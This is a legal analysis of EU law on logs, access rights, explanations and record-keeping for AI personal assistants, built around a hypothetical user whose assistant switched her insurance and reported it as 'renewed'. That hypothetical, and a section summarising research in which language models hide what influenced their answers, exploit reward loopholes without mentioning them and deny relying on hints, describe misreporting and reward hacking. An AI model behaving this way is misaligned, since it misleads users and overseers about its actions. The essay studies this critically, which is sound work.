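The log of even a small errand can contain information about other people. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Keivan Navaie imagines a user who wants a follow-up appointment with a Dr Rossi. The agent uploads the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service and has another service translate a phrase from it. When the appointment clashes with a union meeting, a scheduling plugin negotiates a new time with the people attending. The log would contain the doctor's private message and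 suggest that several people belong to a union. The GDPR protects union membership as sensitive data.

Suppose Anna's assistant was looking for her claims history and opened an email in which her sister wrote about a burst pipe and, further down, about an operation. If Anna asks for a copy of the log, under Article 15(4) the copy must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". Under the EDPB's 2023 guidelines on access, the provider should check whether disclosure would actually harm somebody, weigh the interests on both sides, and then try to respect both, for example by redacting a name. It may withhold only the information for which it can't reconcile those interests.

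The email from Anna's sister should cause no difficulty, because Anna has already received it. The provider has more reason to redact things Anna never saw, such as a complaint by a named customer, which the assistant read while comparing insurers. It has no such reason to hide which insurers received her claims history. The GDPR protects living people, so an insurance company has no data protection right to stay anonymous, though a seller who trades under their own name may have one.

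Careless redaction can make a log useless. If the provider replaced every party's name with the same black bar, Anna couldn't tell whether two mailings went to the same insurer or to two different ones. Consistent labels such as "employee A" would protect the person's identity and still let her follow the sequence of events.

Anna's sister could in principle ask the provider what the assistant recorded about her, because the right of access belongs to anyone whose data a controller processes, not only customers. In practice, she faces three obstacles.

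People have to know that a record holds their data before they can ask for it. The ICO stresses that organisations must be transparent even with people they have no direct relationship with, and calls failing to do so "invisible processing". Article 14 requires organisations to notify people whose data they got from somebody else, but it makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. A provider with millions of users will surely invoke that exception.

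The provider also has to find her in logs that it files by user, where she may appear only as a name in a message. Article 11 doesn't require a controller to collect extra data just to identify people, but she can supply her email address, and Anna's name if she knows that Anna uses the assistant. Those details make the search easy. Searching every user's private mail for her name would be much more intrusive and could bring up strangers who share the name.

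Finally, Article 15(4) now protects Anna, because a full answer could reveal that she uses an assistant, what she told it about her sister and which insurers she approached. The provider could give the sister the statements about her and leave out Anna's affairs, but with only two sisters in the family, she could easily guess that the statements came from Anna. The provider might also argue that it processes the mail only as Anna's processor. If that argument succeeded, Anna would be exempt, the provider would not be the controller, and nobody would have to answer. That result is hard to reconcile with Recital 18, which is a good reason to reject the argument, at least for whatever the provider itself chose to log.

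### How long to keep the log

The GDPR requires controllers to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation). Article 17 lets people demand erasure, for instance when the data is no longer necessary. Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to show that they comply, which is a reason to keep records. But this duty concerns data protection, so it doesn't oblige a provider to keep proof that, for example, its assistant bought a sensible insurance policy.

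The best argument for long retention is that harm can come to light long after the assistant acted. A user may not notice a gap in their insurance cover until there is a flood, and if they trust the weekly summary, they have no reason to save evidence before then. If the provider deletes the log in the meantime, it destroys the main independent check on its own assistant's account, and it may benefit from the loss. Recital 64 doesn't prevent long retention, because a provider can keep the log to let users check and dispute what the assistant did in their name, not just to answer possible requests. Article 17 also has an exception for data needed to establish or defend a legal claim.

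The best argument for short retention is that a log can amount to a second copy of the user's mailbox, including other people's illnesses and bank details, and most errands never lead to a dispute. In Digi (C-77/21), a Hungarian internet and television company copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault, and the copy was still there about a year and a half later, when an ethical hacker got into it. The Court held in 2022 that storage limitation forbids keeping such a database longer than the tests and corrections require. A provider that keeps full logs "for debugging" could face the same objection. The ICO says that organisations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful later, and the same reasoning applies to storage.

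Suppose the assistant bought Anna's policy on 15 September. With a 30-day limit, the log would be gone by 15 October, long before the flood. With a 90-day limit, it would last until 14 December, so a request on 10 December for access and restriction would arrive four days before deletion. Six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for logs of high-risk systems, would keep it until mid-March, which is long enough for this flood but not for one in April.

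A short retention limit does her little harm in a dispute with the insurer, which has the application and the policy. The policy excludes flood damage, and no execution log will change that. In a dispute with the provider, she loses nearly all the evidence that matters, because no bank or insurer has a copy of the entries that show what the assistant read before it paid and why it went looking. The case for short retention relies partly on outside records, so it is weakest in the dispute where the provider has most to lose.

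But to win that dispute, Anna needs only the times and recipients of the calls, the permission behind the purchase, the note that prompted it, and the version of the terms that the assistant read. A provider could keep those entries for as long as she can bring a claim over the policy, and delete the text of unrelated emails within weeks. This seems better than a single deadline for everything, although someone must decide in September which text is unrelated, and an automatic rule will sometimes delete the one email that explains a mistake.

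The authorities lean towards a division like this but don't spell it out. CIANum wants users to be able to see, for each task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and what they exchanged in what order. It also suggests small memories that expire automatically. The AEPD puts more weight on limiting what is stored. It recommends strict deletion periods for each category of data, though neither it nor CIANum proposes a number of days. It also recommends a selective "no log" policy, under which a component such as the language model doesn't store the content of prompts, while the organisation can record that content in a separate log for each use. That would reduce the number of copies, but the remaining log could still hold a great deal of private text.

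Erasure raises the same conflict when users choose to delete their own data. Navaie proposes that when a user deletes an item, the deletion should also reach transcripts, summaries, caches and partner companies' tools, and that the user should get a receipt once it is complete. This protects privacy better than a delete button that clears only the screen. But if Anna had deleted old chats in October, a deletion this thorough might have removed the July remark that explains the purchase. A provider could warn her that a chat led to a contract still in force, and offer to keep the relevant lines under restriction. If her sister asked for erasure instead, the provider could remove the passage about the operation and keep the entry showing that the assistant had opened the email.

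For now, providers largely have to settle these questions themselves. The ICO's report is not formal guidance, as A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out, and the ICO has no authority over how EU countries apply the GDPR. The EDPB could set a common position, but the planned guidelines listed in law.co.il's *EDPB Adopts 2026–2027 Work Program* (2026) cover generative AI, data scraping, political advertising and the overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR. In July, CIANum suggested that the EDPB next write recommendations for companies that develop or deploy agents.

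## What a right to explanation adds

A full answer to Anna's access request would show her each step the assistant took in September, but not necessarily how it chooses between policies or why it chose this one. The provider could truthfully explain that its assistant compares price and cover and takes saved preferences into account. Anna still wouldn't know whether the assistant detected that flood cover was missing and treated that as unimportant, or never detected it.

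A user can ask what the assistant did, how it generally makes such decisions, and why it made this particular one. The right of access covers the first question. Answering the other two requires a right to explanation, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains one.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

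Article 22 doesn't mention explanations. Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but recitals only help interpret the law and aren't binding by themselves. Article 15(1)(h) is binding but vaguer. When a controller makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences.

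In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people only a right to be informed about how a system works in general. The European Parliament had wanted the binding text to include a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but legislators left it in a non-binding recital. Articles 13 and 14 use the same wording as Article 15, and they apply when a controller collects data. The controller has not yet made a decision at that stage, so it can only describe the system.

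Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for instance to contest a decision, and that a request under Article 15 can come after the decision. They also doubted that one can separate the system from the individual result, because anyone who knows exactly how a scoring formula works and which data went into it can work out the score.

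That last argument works well for a credit formula but is much weaker for a language model. Even if Anna knew in general how her assistant works and had every word it read, she could not derive the purchase from that information.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided between the two readings. Others doubted that the right would matter much even if it existed. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that the provision they replaced had had little effect in practice.

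### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice has since settled much of the dispute in two credit cases. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA (C-634/21, formally *OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

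The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because a bank that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases. It worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation. The agency wouldn't owe one, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

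After SCHUFA established who must explain, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) established on 27 February 2025 what they must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. The court in Vienna that had to enforce the order noticed that this explanation contradicted the result.

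That court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To make the answer verifiable, he also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice took a different approach. Its judgment, available in full on the legal database BAILII, recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press summary of the ruling, adds that the person must also be able to understand how the controller used the data. The Court held that complexity doesn't excuse the controller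 from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Wachter and her co-authors were therefore wrong about how the Court would read Article 15, but their warning about the limits of the text still applies, because the right exists only for automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22.

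Under the ruling, a provider can't meet a duty to explain by sending Anna several thousand log entries. She also needs the entries to check the explanation, but they come under the right of access. The Court similarly held that the right to check one's data comes from access in general, not from point (h). It didn't say how a person could check that an explanation is true, which was the Vienna court's main concern.

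A controller can still object that part of an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, but it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court found Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would endanger a business secret. If Anna's provider wanted to hide the instructions that tell its assistant how to rank offers, it could not simply refuse her request. It would have to show them to the authority, and the process could take months.

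### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to explanation, which *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) calls the Act's only right for affected persons. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current wording. A person can ask for an explanation if an organisation has made a decision about them based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, called the deployer, must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

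Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that the decision need not be solely automated. A rejected applicant could use it even if a recruiter made the final choice from an AI ranking. It is narrower in that it applies only to uses listed in Annex III. These include recruitment and credit checks, but for insurance they cover only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes it. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, which is why AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, sees it as overshadowed by its GDPR equivalent.

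Article 86 should apply from the general date of 2 August 2026, but this is not entirely clear because the AI omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Austrian consumer ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), also gave the August 2026 date in a manual written before the omnibus.

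On balance, the right to explanation seems to apply already, although a cautious user would also request an explanation under the GDPR. A company could object that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is itself in Section 1. If that rule doesn't apply until December 2027, no system is legally high-risk yet, and the right doesn't cover any decisions. The wording gives this argument some support. But recital 40 of the omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, justifies the delay by the lack of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and neither prevents an employer from explaining why it rejected someone.

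*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that deployers build their explanations from information that the system's developer must give them under Article 13. But the omnibus postponed Article 13, so until late 2027 an employer may have to explain a system whose developer is not yet required to provide that information.

### Whether these rights fit an assistant

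The two rights assume that an organisation decides about a person, as a bank does about a borrower, whereas a personal assistant makes decisions on the person's behalf and supposedly in her interest. How much this difference matters varies from case to case.

In the insurance switch, the purchase and the cancellation were decisions in the broad sense that the Court adopted in SCHUFA, and they had legal effects because they created one contract and ended another. They also appear to be solely automated. The provider could argue that Anna was the human involved, because she had given the assistant permission to buy and cancel. But she gave that permission in general terms, and nobody looked at this policy before the assistant paid for it. If she had approved the purchase on a screen showing only the price, the provider's argument would be stronger but still doubtful. European regulators' guidelines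 on Article 22 call for meaningful human review by someone with the authority to change the decision, and approving a price is hardly a review of the cover.

The difficult premise is that Anna was "subject to" the decision. The provider would say that Article 22 protects people from decisions that others impose on them, and that an assistant is the user's own instrument. The safeguards support the provider's reading because they don't suit this case well. Anna can contest the purchase with the provider, but the provider can't undo her contract with the insurer. On the other hand, Article 22 doesn't distinguish between decisions based on whose interest they serve. The GDPR's definition of profiling also includes predicting a person's preferences, which the assistant did when it turned one remark about premiums into a standing preference. The gap that troubled the Court in SCHUFA also exists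 here, because the insurer doesn't know why the assistant picked its policy, and only the provider can find out.

No ruling of the Court covers this. Anna's argument seems respectable, and it is stronger for the inferred preference than for the purchase itself. Providers would have good reason to resist it, because Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions. Every significant purchase made without the user's approval would have to be necessary for her contract with the provider or have her explicit consent, and the provider would need staff to review contested purchases. The Digital Omnibus proposal would make the contract exception easier to use, since a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* expects agreement on the parts still under negotiation in the first half of 2027.

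Article 86 doesn't give Anna a right to an explanation here, because home insurance isn't in Annex III. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so if Anna is the one using the assistant, there may be no deployer to ask.

Suppose that in October a company emailed Anna a job offer with a deadline, and the assistant filed the message with the advertising and never mentioned it. The filing was automated, and it was arguably a decision, since under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". But it had no legal effect, and whether it affected Anna significantly depends on whether she would have taken the job. The recital's own example, automated recruitment, concerns an employer's system that rejects an applicant, whereas this employer offered Anna a job. Article 86 doesn't help either, since handling a job offer doesn't make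 a mail assistant a recruitment system under Annex III.

Anna would also have to learn of the offer before she could ask about it. The log might then show that the assistant archived the message at 9:14, which would at least prove that it arrived. If the assistant only read the message and left it out of the morning summary, the log would show only that it opened the message. Anna has a weaker claim to an explanation in this case than in the other two, although she needs one more.

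The last case fits the law best. Suppose the insurer Anna never joined had offered flood cover, but its software refused her within seconds because of her claims history. The assistant took the other offer and didn't report the refusal. Here an organisation did decide about her, without a human, and a refusal of home insurance is plausibly as significant as a refusal of credit, especially for someone whose mortgage requires cover. She can ask the insurer for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). If the insurer relied heavily on a score from an outside firm, she can ask that firm too, under SCHUFA.

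The refusal went to the assistant rather than to Anna, as did any notice that the insurer decides automatically. The assistant also supplied the data for the application. If it attached an old claim that belonged to Anna's sister, the insurer could accurately explain a refusal that was based on the wrong facts. Anna would need the insurer's explanation to learn that the claim counted against her, and her provider's log to learn how it got into the application.

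### What a language model's own explanation is worth

If the provider owes Anna an explanation, or wants to be helpful, the easiest method is to ask the model why it bought the policy. It will produce a fluent answer. Researchers can test whether that answer describes what drove the purchase, but so far they have mostly run such tests with exam-style questions, not with assistants that spend money.

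The usual experiment resembles the Court's suggestion in Dun & Bradstreet. Researchers change one thing in the model's input and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that thing influenced the answer, and an explanation that leaves it out is at best incomplete.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would disclose what had influenced their answers on 13 reasoning tasks. They either reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A), or had the user suggest an answer. The models followed these cues to wrong answers, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and wrote plausible arguments for those answers. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for such answers and found one that mentioned the cue.

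In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The degree of dependence varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning.

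Newer models, which companies train to reason at length before answering, disclose what influenced their answers more often than older ones, but not often enough to rely on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both mentioned the hints less often on harder questions. The researchers also trained models in environments with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models used the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in under 2%.

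Unprompted contradictions are much rarer. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and justified each answer with a different argument. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did it in 0.04%. But the test detects only contradictions, so a model consistently swayed by the same unmentioned factor would pass it.

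A model that explains its answer after the fact may also have no access to how it reached that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden extended the hint experiments by asking models directly about the hints. The models denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed them to use hints.

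But there is also good evidence that a model's written reasoning can be informative. The evaluator METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that simple hints are an unfair test, because a model can follow them without writing anything down. When METR used clues too complicated to follow that way, the models nearly always worked through them in the text. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning detects misbehaviour better than one that sees only its actions.

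For Anna, this suggests that the reasoning text from September is worth reading if the provider kept it, because a model has to write down work like comparing two policies over dozens of calls. But the note that she prefers cheaper premiums is more like a simple hint, so it could have influenced the whole comparison without appearing in the text. The percentages in these studies don't carry over to her assistant, because providers have replaced most of the models tested and buying insurance is different from answering exam questions.

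An answer the model writes in December deserves less trust than either. By then the provider may be running a newer model, which would read the line about €84 and generate a reason that fits it. Dun & Bradstreet requires the provider to explain the procedure and principles actually applied, and a reason generated three months later is poor evidence of those.

### What the log can establish instead

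Some parts of a "why" are ordinary facts, and the surrounding software can record them at the time without asking the model anything.

| Fact | What an entry could show in Anna's case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | No request from her that day; a standing task to watch household bills | Whether she meant it to cover changing insurers |
| The inputs read | The assistant loaded page 1 of the new policy terms but not page 6, which lists the exclusions | Whether page 6 would have changed the choice |
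| The memory used | The software gave the model the note on cheaper premiums | How much weight the note had |
| The permission relied on | The setting that allowed purchases and cancellations without approval | Whether she understood the setting |

In this version of events, Anna can answer her most important question from the second row. The flood exclusion was never in the assistant's input, so the assistant didn't weigh it and dismiss it. The row is stronger evidence of this than any statement from the model could be. If the assistant had loaded page 6, the log wouldn't have shown whether it weighed the exclusion, and Anna would again have to rely on the reasoning text.

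The provider could test how much the note mattered by rerunning the September session without it, giving the model the saved web pages and replies. A model's output varies between runs, so a single rerun would prove little. If the assistant switched insurers in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 without it, Anna would have a fair answer, much like the kind the Court suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. But the provider can do this only if it has kept the complete inputs and can still run the same model.

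## Record-keeping duties outside data protection law

The GDPR doesn't oblige the provider to keep the inputs from Anna's September session for her benefit, but several other laws cover records of what a person or a machine did. Anna needs to know what each one requires someone to record, how long they must keep the record, and whether she can see it.

| Law | What someone must record | For how long | Whether the user can see it |
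|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Events that help to detect risks and monitor the system | At least six months | The Act gives her no right to |
| Law of agency, for human agents | Money and property they handle for someone else; in Germany, the errand as a whole | No fixed period | Yes, they owe the account to her |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing new | No period | Only in a lawsuit, and only what still exists |
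| Payment law | That the customer authenticated a payment and that it went through correctly | Customers have up to 13 months to dispute a payment | The bank must prove it if she disputes the payment |
| Data Act | Nothing new | No fixed period | Yes, for data about connected devices |

### Logs under the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the purposes the log must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Article lists specific entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. Another system's log could therefore comply without containing the insurance terms an assistant read.

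Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to do the same, in each case as far as the logs are under its control. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the deployer's minimum at six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. A provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority may be able to study a system's design long after the logs of what it did have been deleted.

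None of these duties applies yet. The AI omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers update assistants often, so the exemption may not last long for these systems, but it is unclear how much a new model version must change an assistant's design to end it.

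Even then, most personal assistants will fall outside the duties. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and Annex III does not list sorting mail or buying home insurance. Under the omnibus, AI used solely for user assistance or convenience, without a safety role, is also not a safety component of a product. This rules out the other basis for classifying most assistants as high-risk, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

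Providers that advertise an assistant for everything have less reason to assume it isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) proposes that a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Arthur Cox reports that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, so asking the user to approve each step wouldn't help either. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but if the final version keeps this passage, an assistant that its provider also promotes for screening job applicants could need a log, even for customers who only use it to pay bills.

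Such a log would still be meant for providers and deployers, who use it to monitor the system, and for authorities, who can ask for it to check compliance. The omnibus lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, order companies it supervises to retain the data and documents it needs. Anna could complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but she couldn't demand a copy of the log.

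The AI Act treats high-risk AI much like other dangerous products, whose makers have to satisfy inspectors, but it also helps people indirectly. Suppose that in 2028 an employer rejects Anna with the help of a high-risk recruitment system. The AI Act requires the employer to keep the log for at least six months, and the GDPR gives her access to any of her personal data in it. For her home insurance, she has the same right of access, but nobody has a matching duty to keep the log.

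### The duty of human agents to account

People have long had others buy, sell and sign for them, and the law of agency governs these arrangements. The person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. Because the principal often can't see what the agent does, the agent has to keep records and show them to the principal, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

In the United States, the usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers. Section 8.12 requires an agent to keep the principal's property apart from other people's, and to "keep and render accounts" of money or property the agent receives or pays out for the principal. An agreement can change the duty to account. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows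 or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties, unless the agent has a superior duty to keep them confidential.

Some statutes require records of more than money. The Maine Legislature's *Title 18-C, §5-914. AGENT'S DUTIES* requires someone acting under a power of attorney to keep a record of all receipts, disbursements and transactions made for the principal. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, on which Maine modelled its law, normally gives the agent 30 days to respond when the principal asks to see the record.

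Under section 666 of the German Civil Code, someone who carries out a task for a principal must pass on necessary information without being asked, report on the state of the matter on request, and render an account once the task is done. If money is involved, section 259 requires an orderly statement of income and expenditure, with receipts where customary. If there is reason to think the statement was prepared carelessly, the principal can demand a formal declaration that it is complete, and making a false declaration is a crime.

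If a human helper had switched Anna's insurance, even an account of the money alone would have shown the new insurer's name, which contradicts "renewed". The duty to inform would have required the helper to tell her about the missing flood protection. A helper who hadn't read as far as page 6 couldn't easily plead ignorance, because a person choosing an insurance policy should know what it excludes.

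These rules set no fixed retention period. An agent has to keep whatever records it needs to give the account, and courts tend to resolve doubts against an agent who kept poor records. But if Anna's provider is missing a log, that mostly hurts Anna rather than the provider.

### Whether a provider owes the same account

The model itself owes Anna no duties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Its official comments treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the assistant is a tool rather than a broker, and Anna made the purchase herself.

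The provider is a legal person, so it could be her agent, but only if it agreed to act for her and not merely to supply software. Consumer terms generally avoid promising this. *Loyal Agent Evals*, a proposal from Loyal Agents for testing assistants against legal duties, notes that paying for a higher consumer tier generally doesn't change this. But in professional software, especially legal services, providers often accept a limited agency role, because lawyers couldn't otherwise use the product without risking confidentiality. Loyal Agents concludes that the consumer terms are a market choice.

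That is a good argument for extending the duty. A provider that advertises an assistant as acting for its users, and holds the only full record of what it did, is well placed to give an account. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* applies agency duties to companies that offer agents for transactions. Under German law, a user could rely on section 675, which extends section 666 to paid contracts for looking after someone else's financial interests. A service that monitors bills and looks for better deals seems to fit that description, though a court might still see it as a software subscription. If the court agreed with Anna that section 675 applied, she might be able to challenge as unfair a clause in the provider's standard terms that removed the duty to account.

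The age of agency law is also an argument for building on it. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance, and proposes updating agency law step by step. The duty to account would be a sensible first step because nobody would have to decide what loyalty means for a language model.

*AI Agents are not ready* argues against applying agency law to AI agents. Agency law assumes one agent and one principal, but the user and the companies that train, host and adapt a model all shape what it does. The paper also argues that AI agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that liability can't deter them. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law to identify the problems with AI agents, but doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and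 that operate at great speed and scale. Providers could add that they charge only a modest monthly fee, while full fiduciary duties would make them answer for whether every task was wise.

These objections work better against treating the model as an agent than against making the provider keep accounts. Liability can deter a company even if it can't deter a model. A company can also disclose which payments its software made even if it can't explain why the model made them. The involvement of several companies is a more serious problem. If one trains the model, another runs the assistant and a third supplies the shopping tool, each may give a truthful but partial account. But the user has a contract with only one or two of them, and the law could make the one she deals with responsible for assembling the full account.

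For now, a US user whose terms reject agency would probably lose, while a German user has a respectable but untested claim. Anna might do better under insurance law. The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive requires those who sell or arrange insurance for pay to establish the customer's demands and needs before the contract, and German brokers must document their advice and give it to the customer. If the provider counted as an intermediary, it should have asked her about floods. The provider would answer that customers pay it for a general assistant, not for arranging insurance.

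The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers that drafts model laws, has worked on rules for digital assistants. Its earlier principles on automated decision-making, as listed by Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), call for traceable and reasoned decisions and put the risk on the operator. Its later *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* sets out design requirements for assistants and rules for their suppliers. None of this binds a provider unless it becomes part of a law or contract. The ELI is also drafting model contract terms in a project due to run until March 2027, and these could be a quicker way to put a duty to account into consumer contracts.

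### Evidence in a lawsuit

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) doesn't require anyone to create an action history, but a company that hides one is more likely to have to pay damages. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, including software that runs in the cloud or elsewhere. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

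Under Article 9, a person who sues for compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, which would help someone facing several thousand log entries.

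If the defendant fails to disclose, Article 10 requires the court to presume the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the damage, and normally also that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume whichever of them the claimant shows to be likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

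A provider only has to disclose evidence it still has. If it deleted the September log on schedule in October, it hasn't obviously withheld anything, so a short retention period could protect it from the presumption of a defect. The directive partly addresses this weakness for products that the law requires to keep logs. According to its recitals, a court should also presume a defect if such a product cannot keep them. But this depends on a logging duty in another law, such as Article 12 of the AI Act, and most assistants are not subject to one.

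Anna probably can't use the new directive anyway. The provider supplied her assistant before the cut-off date, so the 1985 directive applies unless a later update substantially modified the assistant. The bigger problem is that the new rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The assistant cost her an insurance payment, but it didn't cause the water damage to her floor. She would have a much better case if it had switched off the heating while she was away and the pipes had frozen, or if it had deleted ten years of family photographs.

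The 2019 directive on digital content and digital services may suit Anna better. If a fault appears while a company is continuously supplying a service, the company has to prove that the service conformed to the contract. A provider that had deleted its log would struggle to do so. The directive offers repair of the service, a lower price or an end to the contract. It leaves damages to national law, so Anna would need a national rule to recover the cost of the floor.

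### Payments and signed mandates

Payment law gives users stronger protection against a narrower danger, unauthorised payments. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that the customer authenticated it and that it was accurately recorded and not affected by a technical fault. A record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The customer must report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months at the latest. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects fraud.

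So Anna wouldn't have to prove that she never authorised the premium. But she arguably did authorise it, by connecting her card and allowing the assistant to make purchases. Payment law protects her from payments she didn't consent to, but not from a bad insurance policy. If she had set a limit of €300 and the assistant had spent €500, her case would be stronger, but the bank would have seen only valid card details. The bank might also argue that she was grossly negligent in giving those details to software.

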